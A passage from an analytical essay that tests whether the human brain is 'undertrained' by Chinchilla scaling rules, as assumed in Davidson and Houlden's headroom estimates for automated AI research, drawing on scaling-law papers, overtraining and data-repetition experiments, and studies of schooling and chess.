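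On training compute alone, this kind of long training is a loss. It may still count as progress in the simulation, because Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when a lab can run twice as many copies on the same hardware. A lab that trains a model once and then runs a million copies of it might reasonably choose to overtrain. But Davidson and Houlden's headroom estimate covers only training efficiency, so savings in the compute needed to run the model can't justify the multiplier for longer training.

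### How researchers counted the switch to Chinchilla's proportions

AI developers already made one large change in how long they train when they switched from the balance of model size and training data that Kaplan's group recommended to the one Chinchilla recommended. People who measure algorithmic progress had to decide whether to count this as a software improvement.

Researchers have mostly counted the longer training that the Chinchilla rule calls for as an efficiency gain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how much less compute a developer would need under the Chinchilla rule to match the lowest loss that the Kaplan rule could reach at each budget. The saving was 1.75-fold for a model of GPT-2's size and about 4-fold for one the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They describe this as an improvement in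 algorithms.

The main statistical analysis in the same paper, however, would classify the switch differently. Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and used Shapley values to split the improvement between pairs of models into four parts. Two parts are scaling, from more parameters and more data, and two are efficiency, from better use of each. They count both kinds of scaling as compute, which accounts for between 60 and 95 per cent of the gains. None of their pairs includes Chinchilla, but efficiency in this analysis depends only on a model's date. If a model had Gopher's compute and four times its text, they would therefore attribute the gain to data scaling, and so to compute.

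Gundlach and colleagues treat the switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's as algorithmic progress that grows with scale. They take the Chinchilla formula as true, assume that a developer splits a given number of FLOP between model size and training data by Kaplan's rule, and calculate how much less compute the best split would have needed to reach the same loss. This calculation is equivalent to the fixed-FLOP test. The gain is about 1.0 at 1e19 FLOP, 1.8 at 1e21, 7 at 1e23 and 46 at 1e25. It would exceed 1,000 at ASARA's 1e28, though nobody would have followed Kaplan's rule at that scale. The two rules nearly agree at the sizes that Kaplan's group tested, which helps to explain why the group missed the difference.

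The two studies disagree about PaLM, which took about 2.5e24 FLOP to train, based on its size and its 1.44 tokens per parameter. Ho and colleagues get a fourfold gain at that scale, while the equation of Gundlach and colleagues gives about 26-fold. Their figure is higher because their version of Kaplan's rule would have produced a model with 2.3 trillion parameters, more than four times PaLM's actual size. The Chinchilla formula, applied to PaLM as Google trained it, gives a waste factor of 3.6. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which recipe many developers were following. So even with a fixed budget and public records, the size of the gain depends on a guess about what developers would otherwise have done.

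Gundlach and colleagues estimate total progress from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 3,360. The switch accounts for a factor of 3.7, a little under a sixth of the total in orders of magnitude, and the move to Transformers accounts for most of the rest. The estimate is fragile because their experiments stopped at about 1e18 FLOP, and Epoch AI says the paper involves "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two slopes by up to a quarter gives totals from 485 to 35,860.

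Still, both papers put the gain in actual practice at about four, far below 100,000. The gap is not surprising, since PaLM had about a fourteenth of the recommended data for its size and the brain, by the same rule, has a two-millionth. Gains from real reallocation therefore support the direction of Davidson and Houlden's multiplier but provide very little evidence about its size.

### Software, compute or a term of its own

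Davidson and Houlden count longer training as software because they define software as every source of progress except additional compute. This definition makes sense because it leaves out no source of progress, and because the natural question for a simulation that holds compute constant is how much everything else can improve.

The simulation's estimate of the recent pace of software progress is based partly on Ho and colleagues' finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight or nine months. Ho and colleagues say their method cannot tell whether models need less data because the data got better or because the algorithms did. The estimated pace therefore already includes gains from better data, so it would be inconsistent to leave those gains out of the remaining headroom.

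The argument for counting longer training as more compute is that a learner of a given size must use more FLOP to train on more data. For most of the history of AI, developers trained on more data because they could afford to. Gundlach and colleagues argue that what looks like steady invention may largely reflect budgets that grew about fourfold a year, which let developers benefit from a few ideas that work better at scale. Epoch AI notes that simulations of a software intelligence explosion assume past gains came from research effort, so if growing budgets produced many of those gains, the simulations overstate what research can do when compute is fixed.

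That argument is right about a longer life for a full-sized brain, and about any advantage that appears only beyond the lab's budget. It does not cover Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher, which took research to find but used no extra FLOP. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* shows that the Chinchilla rule is derived by fixing the compute budget, setting the number of tokens to whatever that budget allows for a model of a given size, and then finding the size with the lowest loss.

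A third approach, suggested by a reader's objection in the online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, gives data its own term. The reader found it strange that the paper counts all data as "software". The reader argued that much of the recent progress came from using up an overhang, because the internet and most of the world's books already existed and developers only needed enough compute to use them. Automated researchers can't discover a second internet, but the simulation seems to assume they can if it turns their labour into software and software includes data.

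Davidson accepted most of this. He called the lack of careful thought about data "one of the biggest weaknesses of this model", and of most thinking about the intelligence explosion. AI systems would have to produce their own data, for example by finding untapped sources, building virtual environments to practise in, or recording their own work on difficult tasks. He doubted that they would have anything as easy to use as the internet, but said that internet text is badly suited to teaching real-world tasks and that AI systems with plenty of labour to spare might design much better courses of study. The reader replied that this limited how much the model would change their mind.

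In the fixed-FLOP test, a smaller learner uses the compute it saves to train on more experience. This assumes that enough useful experience exists. Neither more chips nor a better learning rule will supply a thousand years of fresh, useful material. If the material runs out, the gain stops, however much headroom remains in theory.

It is unclear how much better data has contributed to software progress so far. Epoch AI suspects that it accounts for most of the measured gain. Its best guess is that software efficiency improves about tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2 after nearly six years, and the two models don't look different enough to explain that. But Gundlach and colleagues, citing a large comparison of training sets, note that most historical web datasets are within about a factor of three of one another in efficiency. When Ho and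 colleagues tried to separate gains in data efficiency from gains in parameter efficiency, the data gains were much larger, but one of the same researchers says in the Epoch AI essay that small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the result.

A separate term for data would also have to account for how quality and quantity interact. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data is better. Davidson and Houlden list a gain of 3 to 300 times for better teaching material alongside the gain for more of it. By the Chinchilla formula, better proportions could save a factor of about 47,000 with ordinary material, but only about 500 if better material had already made each of the brain's data points worth 300 ordinary ones. The total is about 14 million either way, so better material gets credit for a factor of 28,000 if it is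 counted first and 300 if it is counted second. A forecaster who takes the larger figure for both material and proportions will count the same improvement twice.

In practice, gains don't always multiply. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements to language models one at a time, and the separate gains multiplied to 21.7x. When they made all the changes to the same model, the gain was 7.9x, which on a logarithmic scale is about two thirds of what the separate results predicted. Davidson and Houlden multiply seven separate guesses, then cut the upper end of the result from 14 OOMs to 10, partly because they worried about counting some gains twice. That cut happens to be proportionally about as large as the shortfall in the experiment.

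## Is the human brain really undertrained?

All the gains calculated so far rest on the assumption that the human brain takes in far too little data for its size. There is a good evolutionary argument for expecting some imbalance, but it is much more doubtful that it is anywhere near as large as the Chinchilla rule implies.

### The price of a longer childhood

The Chinchilla rule gives equal weight to making a model 1 per cent larger and making its training text 1 per cent longer, because each adds 1 per cent to the training compute. In evolution, the two have different disadvantages. A larger brain burns more energy, while more experience before adulthood requires a longer childhood, which leaves more time to die before having children. In an online discussion of the Chinchilla result in 2022, one participant argued that doubling the data is plausibly a much greater evolutionary disadvantage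 than doubling the brain. If so, brains should have more synapses than the Chinchilla rule would recommend for the amount of experience they get.

Biologists do see disadvantages in slow growth. An American Scientist review (2008) of a book on human immaturity notes that it demands more of parents and raises the risk that offspring will die before reproducing. Slow growth has nonetheless evolved repeatedly. The book chapter *Anthropological and Evolutionary Demography* lists time to "grow and program larger brains" among the benefits of reproducing later. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay about why brains and AI models learn differently, observes that intelligence goes with long childhoods in primates, whales, elephants and birds. Some comparative research on mammals suggests that the length of development determines brain size. If so, the two could not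 evolve independently, which would somewhat weaken the argument.

The Chinchilla formula predicts that, for a brain with 1e14 synapses and 1e9 data points, 1 per cent more experience would lower the loss about 145 times as much as 1 per cent more synapses. Natural selection would leave a brain in that state only if the extra experience also carried a fitness penalty about 145 times as large.

According to the formula, a brain that lost 99 per cent of its synapses could make up for it with about two and a half more years of experience. It is hard to see why evolution would have kept a hundred times as many synapses, in an organ that uses so much energy, to save two and a half years. The evolutionary argument therefore makes some undertraining likely, but it can't explain a two-million-fold shortfall. Either the formula is wrong about brains, or one data point per second is the wrong count.

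### Counting what a person takes in

The size of the brain's data shortfall depends on the unit used to count data. Hoffmann and colleagues counted tokens and found that a model needs about 20 per parameter. If they had counted passages of 1,000 tokens, the same experiments would have given 0.02 passages per parameter. A brain with one data point for every 100,000 synapses falls short by a factor of two million if a data point is treated as a token, but by a factor of 2,000 if it is treated as a passage. The rule doesn't indicate whether a second of waking life is more like a token or a passage.

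The online post *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* estimates the brain's training data by adding up everything the senses detect. It assumes that the eyes' 130 million light-sensitive cells each send one bit ten times a second, which comes to 153 petabytes over thirty years. Touch adds about 5 petabytes, and hearing, smell and taste add little. At five bytes per token, the total is 31,728 trillion tokens, or about 3e16. That is more than 300 tokens per synapse, so by this count the brain has had plenty of data.

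The post offers this as a high estimate, and readers quickly lowered it. The optic nerve carries only about 1 to 10 megabits per second, so much of what the eye's cells detect never leaves the eye. Using the higher rate for vision alone and subtracting time asleep, the poster got 157 trillion tokens, 200 times fewer than the original estimate. Another reader replied that the brain processes only a small fraction of that.

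Gwern rejects the whole approach, arguing that most sensory input is redundant. A person sitting in a room looking at a screen receives a huge number of bits, but nearly all of them are predictable from the moment before. He adds that estimates of the information in an image are usually a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. He also notes that blind people and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems), which would be impossible if the brain needed all that bandwidth. This argument works well against counting raw bits but is weaker against a moderate count, since blind people still hear speech and deaf people still read.

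Measurements of human behaviour, in tasks such as typing, give roughly 10 bits per second, far less than the senses take in. At the post's 40 bits per token, that is a quarter of a token per second, or 2.4e8 tokens in thirty years. But text is predictable, and by the Chinchilla formula a perfect model would need only about 2.4 bits per token. At that rate, 10 bits per second is about four tokens per second, or 4e9 in thirty years. Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1e9 lies between the two estimates. This agreement doesn't settle much, because the rate at which people act is not the rate at which they learn.

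A rate of 100 data points per second falls between these extremes. A person would reach it by taking in a new scene worth 300 tokens every three seconds, which adds up to 1e11 data points in thirty years.

To see how each count affects the gain, we can compare the lowest-compute model that matches the brain with two baselines. The first is the compute that the formula assigns to the brain, which is 6 FLOP per synapse per data point and so grows with the count. The second is the 1e24 FLOP that Davidson and Houlden use for a human lifetime.

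| What counts as data | Data points by age thirty | Gain over the formula's own compute (OOMs) | Gain over 1e24 FLOP (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, at 40 bits per token | 2.4e8 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| One data point per second | 1e9 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| A hundred data points per second | 1e11 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Signals in the optic nerve | 1.6e14 | 0.8 | none |
| Everything the senses detect | 3.2e16 | 0.0 | none |

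The last column matters more for headroom, because Davidson and Houlden start their calculation from 1e24 FLOP. At 100 data points per second, the formula's own baseline is 6e25 FLOP, which implies a brain running at 6e16 FLOP per second, near the top of Carlsmith's range. Measured from 1e24 FLOP instead, the gain is only about 20 times, and it disappears at about 500 data points per second. Above that rate, the matching model needs more than 1e24 FLOP, so a brain that runs on 1e24 FLOP is already more efficient than any well-proportioned language model.

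A higher count of data points also makes the brain's size easier to explain. At 100 data points per second, a brain that lost 99 per cent of its synapses would need about ten more years of experience to make up for the loss, but at the optic nerve's rate it would need more than 800. This is some reason to doubt the lowest counts, if the formula describes brains at all.

The number of parameters is just as uncertain. Gwern notes that neuroscientists often take each synapse to be worth thousands of artificial parameters. But Davidson and Houlden write in the Forethought paper that a brain can't use the same connection weights in different places, as AI models do. It may therefore have to learn the same thing many times over, which would leave it with fewer distinct parameters than synapses. Neither point changes the last column much, because the formula's penalty for the brain's limited size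 is so small that the brain's predicted performance depends almost entirely on the data.

The data count can therefore shrink the multiplier or remove it, but nobody knows the right count, so the main effect is a wider range. In the online discussion of the Forethought paper, Davidson agreed that it would be fair to use a much wider range for the effective limits than the simulation does, which he took to mean more probability on very dramatic intelligence explosions. For this item on his list, though, most of the widening is downwards, because counts above one per second are easy to justify and lower the gain, while only the strictest reading of the behavioural figure raises it.

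### A formula for predicting text

Even with an agreed count, the formula would still describe language models that learn to predict text. It measures success by loss, and two learners with the same loss can have very different abilities. Gwern suggests that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, already predicts the next token better than people do, though it is far worse than them at almost any real task. If so, a tiny model could match a person's loss, as the formula implies, and we would still know little about how much compute a lab would need to train an AI researcher.

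The formula also can't account for how little data people need. Under it, making a model with the best ratio of parameters to data infinitely large would let it reach the same loss with only about 8.5 times less data, or about 7 times less in the 2024 refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. People are estimated to need thousands to millions of times less data than language models. If those estimates are even roughly right, no ratio within the formula could match people, so brains must follow a different curve, and the best ratio on that curve is unknown.

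Gwern disputes part of this, arguing that models do about as well as living learners when researchers give both the same small task. His examples include experiments that raise chicks in virtual reality and compare their vision with that of a Transformer given similar input, and a model's ability to learn an unfamiliar language from a single book. The language comparison is fair only in a limited sense, because the model had already read an enormous amount of text, whereas a human learner would have learned a first language from far fewer words.

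Davidson and Houlden's own figures imply that a brain learns far more from a data point than a language model learns from a token. In the first half of their headroom sum, an AI system needs 1e28 FLOP of training to reach the level of a human expert. In the second half, by the Chinchilla formula, the least training compute a language model needs to match a brain is 1.3e19 FLOP. These estimates are nearly 9 OOMs apart, and both can be true only if brains learn that much more from each data point.

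Under the formula, a well-proportioned model trained with 1e28 FLOP has the same predicted loss as a learner with 1e14 parameters and about 1.2e14 tokens. To match it on 1e9 data points, a brain would have to learn about 120,000 tokens' worth from each one. If a better-proportioned learner got as much from each data point, it could match the brain with about a seventh of the compute. So once the two halves of the calculation are consistent, the gain falls from 47,000 times to about 7, slightly below the range of 10 to 100,000. The gain would be about 45 times with ASARA at 1e26 FLOP and less than 2 times at 1e30.

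This calculation still assumes that the formula keeps its shape near 1e14 parameters, where nobody has tested it. It also assumes that ASARA was trained with 2022 methods. With better methods, its 1e28 FLOP would count for more in the formula, which would lower the gain further. Davidson and Houlden could reply that proportions matter more for brains than for Transformers, and nobody can rule that out. But then the Chinchilla result would no longer be evidence for the size of the gain, and the figure of 100,000 would have no source.

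### What a large brain may be for

According to the formula, a model 390,000 times smaller than a brain is just as good. Gwern instead proposes that people learn from so little data because their brains are so large.

Gwern's essay begins with a list of puzzles. A language model can recite a page of text after training on it once, and it knows more facts than any person. People forget nearly all of their early childhood and most of what they read, but they generalise more reliably and make fewer of models' baffling mistakes on simple problems. Gwern compares language models to savants such as Kim Peek, who memorised whole books as a toddler but couldn't explain many common proverbs as an adult. He suspects that memorising too much hinders abstract thought.

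Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps. In Gwern's account, it tends to settle on the nearest parameter values that predict the data well, and these usually encode a patchwork of memorised examples and statistical shortcuts. A general method for solving the same problems may require very different values, and a network of ordinary size needs a huge number of examples that the patchwork handles badly before training moves it that far.

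Gwern argues that a vastly oversized network has smooth paths between distant settings of its weights. Training at a high learning rate throws the network out of the nearby solution, a step he calls catapulting, and training at a low learning rate then lets it settle into a better one. After many of these cycles the network reaches the general method. Along the way it stores little of its training data, because the high learning rates destroy the exact settings that memorising requires. It also performs badly for a long time, much as a child does.

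Gwern's firmest evidence is that larger models lower their loss more per data point than smaller ones do, which he describes as one of the most universal observations in the field. He also cites theoretical work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. A rough estimate from that work is that image classifiers are at least 2 OOMs too small to resist such inputs. Extending this to language, Gwern suggests that a model like GPT-3 might need 100 trillion parameters, which is also Davidson and Houlden's figure for the number of synapses in the brain. He also relies on experiments in which small networks memorise a set of problems and learn to solve new ones only much later.

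Gwern suggests training a network of that size on about 100 million words, which is roughly one token per million parameters, an even lower ratio than the brain's. At the formula's 6 FLOP per parameter per token, each pass through the text would take about 8e22 FLOP, a seventh of what Gopher used. A lab could afford that, although fitting the network into computer memory would be difficult. He recommends cheaper trials first, such as training small models on arithmetic and testing them only on the hardest problems, perhaps one in a thousand. The new recipe would pass if its results on those problems improved faster with more training than those of ordinary training, even if they started out worse.

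According to the essay, almost nobody has studied language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or tried repeated cycles of high and low learning rates on large ones. Gwern, who began the essay in April 2024, rates his confidence in it as "unlikely".

If he is right, a learner with a person's experience should have roughly a brain's proportions. Shrinking it 390,000 times would destroy the ability that the calculation was meant to preserve, and the multiplier for undertraining would disappear. The only option left would be to train a full-sized brain for longer, which is more compute rather than an efficiency gain.

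That conclusion needs one more step, because a large network could be the best way to use 1e9 data points and still be a poor way to use 1e24 FLOP. Gwern explains in a footnote that developers don't train the largest model that fits on their hardware because a smaller one uses less compute per step, so it gets through much more data on the same budget and eventually does better. If useful data were plentiful, a small model trained for longer could still make better use of the same compute, and some of the multiplier would remain. But Gwern thinks it increasingly plausible that people learn with less total compute than language models, as well as less data.

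Critics of the essay have questioned whether networks need to be large. One argued in an online discussion that carefully chosen regularisation (a penalty or constraint that discourages memorising) lets networks learn a general solution smoothly, without memorising first and without a vast surplus of parameters. Another participant replied that this shows only that networks can avoid the memorising phase, and leaves open whether the surplus helps.

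Evidence from brains is mixed. Gwern points out that children who lose half of their brain early in life can recover surprisingly well, that brain size has only a modest effect on intelligence among people, and that ravens and parrots are remarkably intelligent despite their small brains. He takes these facts as signs that human brains are oversized. But they fit the Chinchilla formula just as well, since it also predicts that a brain could lose most of its synapses with little effect on its performance.

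A footnote in the Forethought paper suggests that size matters more than this. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that doubling the computation in a person's lifetime learning corresponds to about 30 IQ points, a figure they use to estimate how much AI could gain by imitating the differences between people. Thirty-year-olds have all lived for the same number of years, so most of the difference in computation between them would have to come from larger or busier brains. But by the Chinchilla formula, doubling the number of synapses lowers the brain's loss by less than 0.002 out of 2.94, which is too small to notice. The estimate therefore treats extra brain as valuable in the item on human differences but almost useless in the item on undertraining, and then multiplies the gains from both.

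### What a genome can pass on

Evolution might also have done much of the brain's training in advance. Under the Chinchilla rule, the brain would need sixty million years of experience at one data point per second, and a person's ancestors have been alive and learning for much longer than that. If newborns inherited that experience, the brain would not be undertrained.

A newborn can directly inherit almost none of what earlier generations learned. A parent passes on a genome of at most about 1e9 bits, or one bit for every 100,000 synapses. That is too little to specify the strength of each connection, so the genome can't work like the stored parameters of a trained model. It also can't hold a large collection of lessons. At 2.4 bits per token, 1e9 bits would store about 400 million tokens of compressed text, less than half of what a person takes in over thirty years at one data point per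 second.

But a few bits can matter a great deal if they describe how to learn. In the discussion of *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, one participant compared evolution to a search over network designs, settings and goals. He gave the example of two twelve-layer networks trained on the same data. One is convolutional, so it looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, and the other connects every unit to every unit in the next layer. They end up doing very different things, but nobody would call the choice of structure earlier training. The other participant, who had called the cortex "heavily pre trained by evolution", eventually agreed that "pre trained" was the wrong term, but still held that evolution greatly narrows what a child has to work out.

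*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an online essay, similarly describes two algorithms. The outer algorithm, evolution, is an automated search, and it found the inner algorithm, which runs in the brain. The essay distinguishes an outer search that does most of the design work from one that only adjusts a few settings in a design that people wrote. In either case, a child inherits a good method of learning but still has to do the learning.

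The quality of the inherited method is an open question. Some animals are clearly born with a lot of ability. Gwern notes that certain prey animals can walk within minutes or hours of birth, partly because they practise by twitching in the womb, whereas a human baby needs more than 5,000 hours before it can crawl. He thinks that attempts to trace complicated human behaviour to specialised inherited modules have failed, and he doubts that evolution gave people very informative expectations about the world. A participant in the debate over his essay disagreed, arguing that evolution could supply simple biases that take few bits to encode but set up the right structure early, whereas a language model would have to discover that structure from data, or might never find it.

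If evolution gave people useful inherited biases, a data point is worth more to a person than to a language model because the person is better prepared to interpret it. The figure of 1e28 FLOP for ASARA already accounts for this advantage. It implies that each data point is worth about 120,000 tokens to a person, whether the advantage comes from inherited biases, a better learning rule or rich sensory input. A forecaster who has already reduced the gain to about 7 times on that basis should not reduce it again for evolution.

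Inherited biases could reduce the gain further only if they depend on the size of the brain. The calculation assumes that a much smaller learner would keep the brain's talent, but biases that evolution tuned for a cortex with 1e14 synapses might not work in a network with a tiny fraction of that number. If they didn't, a lab would have to find new ones. This is possible in principle, since AI researchers can write learning algorithms longer than 1e9 bits, but it would count under Davidson and Houlden's separate items for improving the brain's algorithm.

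Evolution has probably helped some stages of human learning more than others. A reader of the Forethought paper argued that the first year or two of learning look well optimised already, because natural selection has worked on infancy for so long. Someone replied that this argument didn't address the ratio of synapses to data, and asked whether learning from the age of five or six might still leave room for gains of several OOMs. Natural selection has had a very long time to improve how infants learn to see and move, but none to improve how adults learn machine learning. The inherited head start is therefore probably smallest for the skills that matter in forecasts of automated AI research, which makes the case for a longer education stronger there.

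## What have experiments shown about training for longer?

Developers routinely train small language models on far more text than anyone could read in a thousand years, and far more than the 20 tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Their results show what a learner of fixed size gains from extra experience, which can't be tested in people beyond a human lifetime.

### Far past the recommended ratio

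To find out whether models trained for longer eventually stop improving, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. They never trained a model on the same text twice. Loss kept falling up to the longest training runs, which used 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at most 1,000 for the others. Average scores on a large collection of tests rose as the loss fell. An earlier conjecture was that a model below about 30 per cent of the recommended size could never catch up with one of the recommended size, however much text it was trained on. They found no sign of such a threshold, though they note that behaviour could change at higher ratios of tokens to parameters.

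At high ratios of text to parameters, each further cut in loss takes many times more text than the one before. When Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to their own runs, including the longest runs made the curve flatter, so a formula fitted only near the usual ratios overstates how much extra text helps a small model.

At a larger scale, Meta trained Llama 3 8B on up to 15 trillion tokens, 75 times the roughly 200 billion that it estimates a well-proportioned model with 8 billion parameters needs. Performance continued to improve "log-linearly", which means that each tenfold increase in text brought a roughly equal gain.

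Ratios of tokens to parameters have climbed further since then. Liquid AI, which makes small models for phones and laptops, trained a model with 350 million parameters on 28 trillion tokens, according to its *LFM2.5-350M* (2026). It also trained one with 230 million parameters on 19 trillion tokens and, according to its *LFM2.5 2.6B Base*, one with 2.69 billion on 34 trillion. The figures for Llama 2 and Gemma 2 below come from *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Its appendix labels the ratios as multiples of the recommended one, but they are tokens per parameter. The last column uses the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token.

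| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.4 | 20 | 6e23 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 290 | 8e22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 890 | 4e23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 1,900 | 7e23 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 34 | 12,600 | 5e23 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 28 | 80,000 | 6e22 |
| LFM2.5-230M | 19 | 83,000 | 3e22 |

Liquid AI trained one version of its 350-million-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and a later version on 28 trillion. The company reports that the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test of academic subjects, rose from 19.29 to 20.01 per cent. A rival model with a little over twice as many parameters scores 37.42 per cent. The Chinchilla formula also predicts a small gain from the extra text. For a model of this size trained on 10 trillion tokens, the data penalty is only 0.09 and the size penalty is 0.51, so almost tripling the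 text can lower the loss by only about 0.02.

When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, suggested that most language models were undertrained by a factor of 100 to 1,000 or more, meaning that they were still far from the best performance their size allows, according to The Decoder's *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"*. Davidson and Houlden use "undertrained" differently, for a brain that has too little data to make good use of its compute. Llama 3 8B could therefore be undertrained in Karpathy's sense while having nearly a hundred times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Liquid AI's earlier model had about 1,400 times the recommended ratio, and its small gain on MMLU-Pro suggests that at around that point a very small model has little left to gain from more training.

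The same model improved much more at following instructions, from 18.20 to 40.69 on a test called IFBench. But Liquid AI had also added a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and rewards strengthen whatever worked, so the extra text may explain little of this gain. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to measure how performance changes with more reinforcement learning. They found that it follows an S-shaped curve that levels off, and that some training recipes level off much lower than others. On such a curve, more training can't take a model past the level its recipe allows, and raising that level takes better software. Forethought's 2026 article on data bottlenecks adds that what models learn through reinforcement learning still seems to transfer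 rather poorly to other tasks.

### Why developers accept the waste

Liquid AI used extra compute to train its 350-million-parameter model so that running it would take less. Meta had done the same with Llama 3 8B, but to a lesser degree. By the Chinchilla formula, a larger model with a better balance of parameters and training data could match the small model's predicted loss with between a thirtieth and a hundredth of the training compute, but each use would take six or seven times as much compute.

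Running a finished model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. Running a model has therefore used as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens for its users as it saw in training. Sardana and colleagues calculate that a developer who expects users to put 2 trillion tokens through a model can match the quality of a well-proportioned model with 13 billion parameters, using 17 per cent less total compute, by training a model with 7 billion parameters for longer.

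*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, is roughly compute-optimal. Meta trained the smaller models for much longer than is compute-optimal, and they outperform compute-optimal models that need the same compute to run.

Roberts and colleagues extend the argument to models that get several attempts at a question. They used the same amount of compute to train each model, 2.56e19 FLOP, and gave each the same amount for answering. Smaller models could therefore make more attempts, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters, trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, solved 49.9 per cent of questions. The best model with a ratio of tokens to parameters in the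 usual range had 455 million parameters and solved 27.3 per cent. The small model had about 27 attempts and the larger one about two, so much of the gain depends on recognising a right answer among many wrong ones. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters.

### Reading the same text again

When new text runs out, a developer can train on the old text again, and each pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues, in 2023 work summarised in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), found that training for up to about four epochs is almost as good as training on fresh text, after which the gains shrink quickly. Their formula allowed repeats to become nearly worthless but never harmful, which later experiments contradict. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models with 300 million parameters began to overfit when trained too many times on the same 200 million tokens.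 Their loss rose because they learned that particular text at the expense of predicting new text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. For models with between 23 million and 361 million parameters, they first recorded how loss falls when all the text is fresh. They could then take a model that had seen U different tokens over several epochs, for D tokens in total, and find how much fresh text would have given the same loss. If that amount is F, then

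value of a repeated token = (F − U) ÷ (D − U)

A repeat has a value of 1 if it is as good as fresh text and 0 if it adds nothing. A second epoch had a value between 0.87 and 1.02. The average value of repeats fell to 0.5 after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter (counting repeats), and after about ten epochs in runs with 300 per parameter.

If repeats are worth half a fresh reading on average, training for ten epochs is equivalent to training once on 5.5 times as much text, and five epochs to three times as much. Repetition in these experiments therefore increases the effective amount of text by less than one OOM. The well-proportioned learner that produced the upward gain for the brain needs 3,000 lifetimes of experience instead of one, so nearly all of that experience would have to be new, either collected or generated by simulation.

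Chai and Xiong also found that extra compute eventually makes a model worse when the amount of text is fixed. With 500 million different tokens, their fitted curves predicted the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, a larger model, more epochs or both raised the predicted loss. The best number of epochs was also lower for larger models. On a billion different tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

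They summarise the cost of repetition as the loss added by repeating text where fresh text could have been used:

added loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (epochs − 1) × parameters ÷ different tokens

The largest z in the experiments was about 100. A network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, 1e14, would have a z of 100,000 if it trained on 1e9 data points for a second time. The formula would then add thousands of bits per byte to the loss, but random guessing gives a loss of only 8, so the formula can't hold at such a large z. It still suggests that, with present methods, a very large network with little data is the worst candidate for repeated training on the same data.

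Better methods relax these limits somewhat. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on 100 million different tokens. Strong weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling parameters towards zero during training, cut the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42. They then added a second training task, in which the model predicts the next token after random words have been hidden. This lowered the loss of their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, from 3.347 to 3.317, and they estimate that it helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. The second task also increases the compute used in every training step, so it improves sample efficiency but not training efficiency.

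Xu and colleagues also found that the loss from having too little text grew with the size of the model. The Chinchilla formula instead adds separate penalties for limited size and limited data, so extra text lowers the loss of a large model and a small one by the same amount. If the trend Xu and colleagues found continued up to 1e14 parameters, a brain-sized learner would gain more from a longer life than the formula predicts. However, their largest model had 14 parameters for each unique token, while a brain has about 100,000 synapses for each data point.

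According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), getting the lowest loss from repeated training on a fixed pool of text may take a prohibitive number of sequential steps, even for a developer with unlimited compute.

### Extra years for people

The best-known evidence on extra human learning comes from studies of schooling. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. It included only studies that could separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of abler children to stay at school longer. These studies controlled for an earlier test score, used changes in the school-leaving age, or compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. An extra year of education raised scores by roughly 1 to 5 IQ points, depending on the method.

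That effect is substantial, but it comes from how people spent their time, not from living longer. The studies compare people of about the same age, or adjust for age, so everyone has had about the same number of seconds of experience and amount of brain computation. Davidson and Houlden have separate items for learning from more relevant material and from better material, and the schooling results belong there. Using them as evidence for longer training too would count the same gain twice.

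Careers come closer to the right experiment, since a sixty-year-old has had twice the experience of a thirty-year-old. Performance in chess is unusually easy to measure because a computer can judge every move. *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) used this method on more than 24,000 games that world champions and their opponents played over 125 years. Performance rose steeply until the early twenties, levelled off, peaked at about 35 and later declined.

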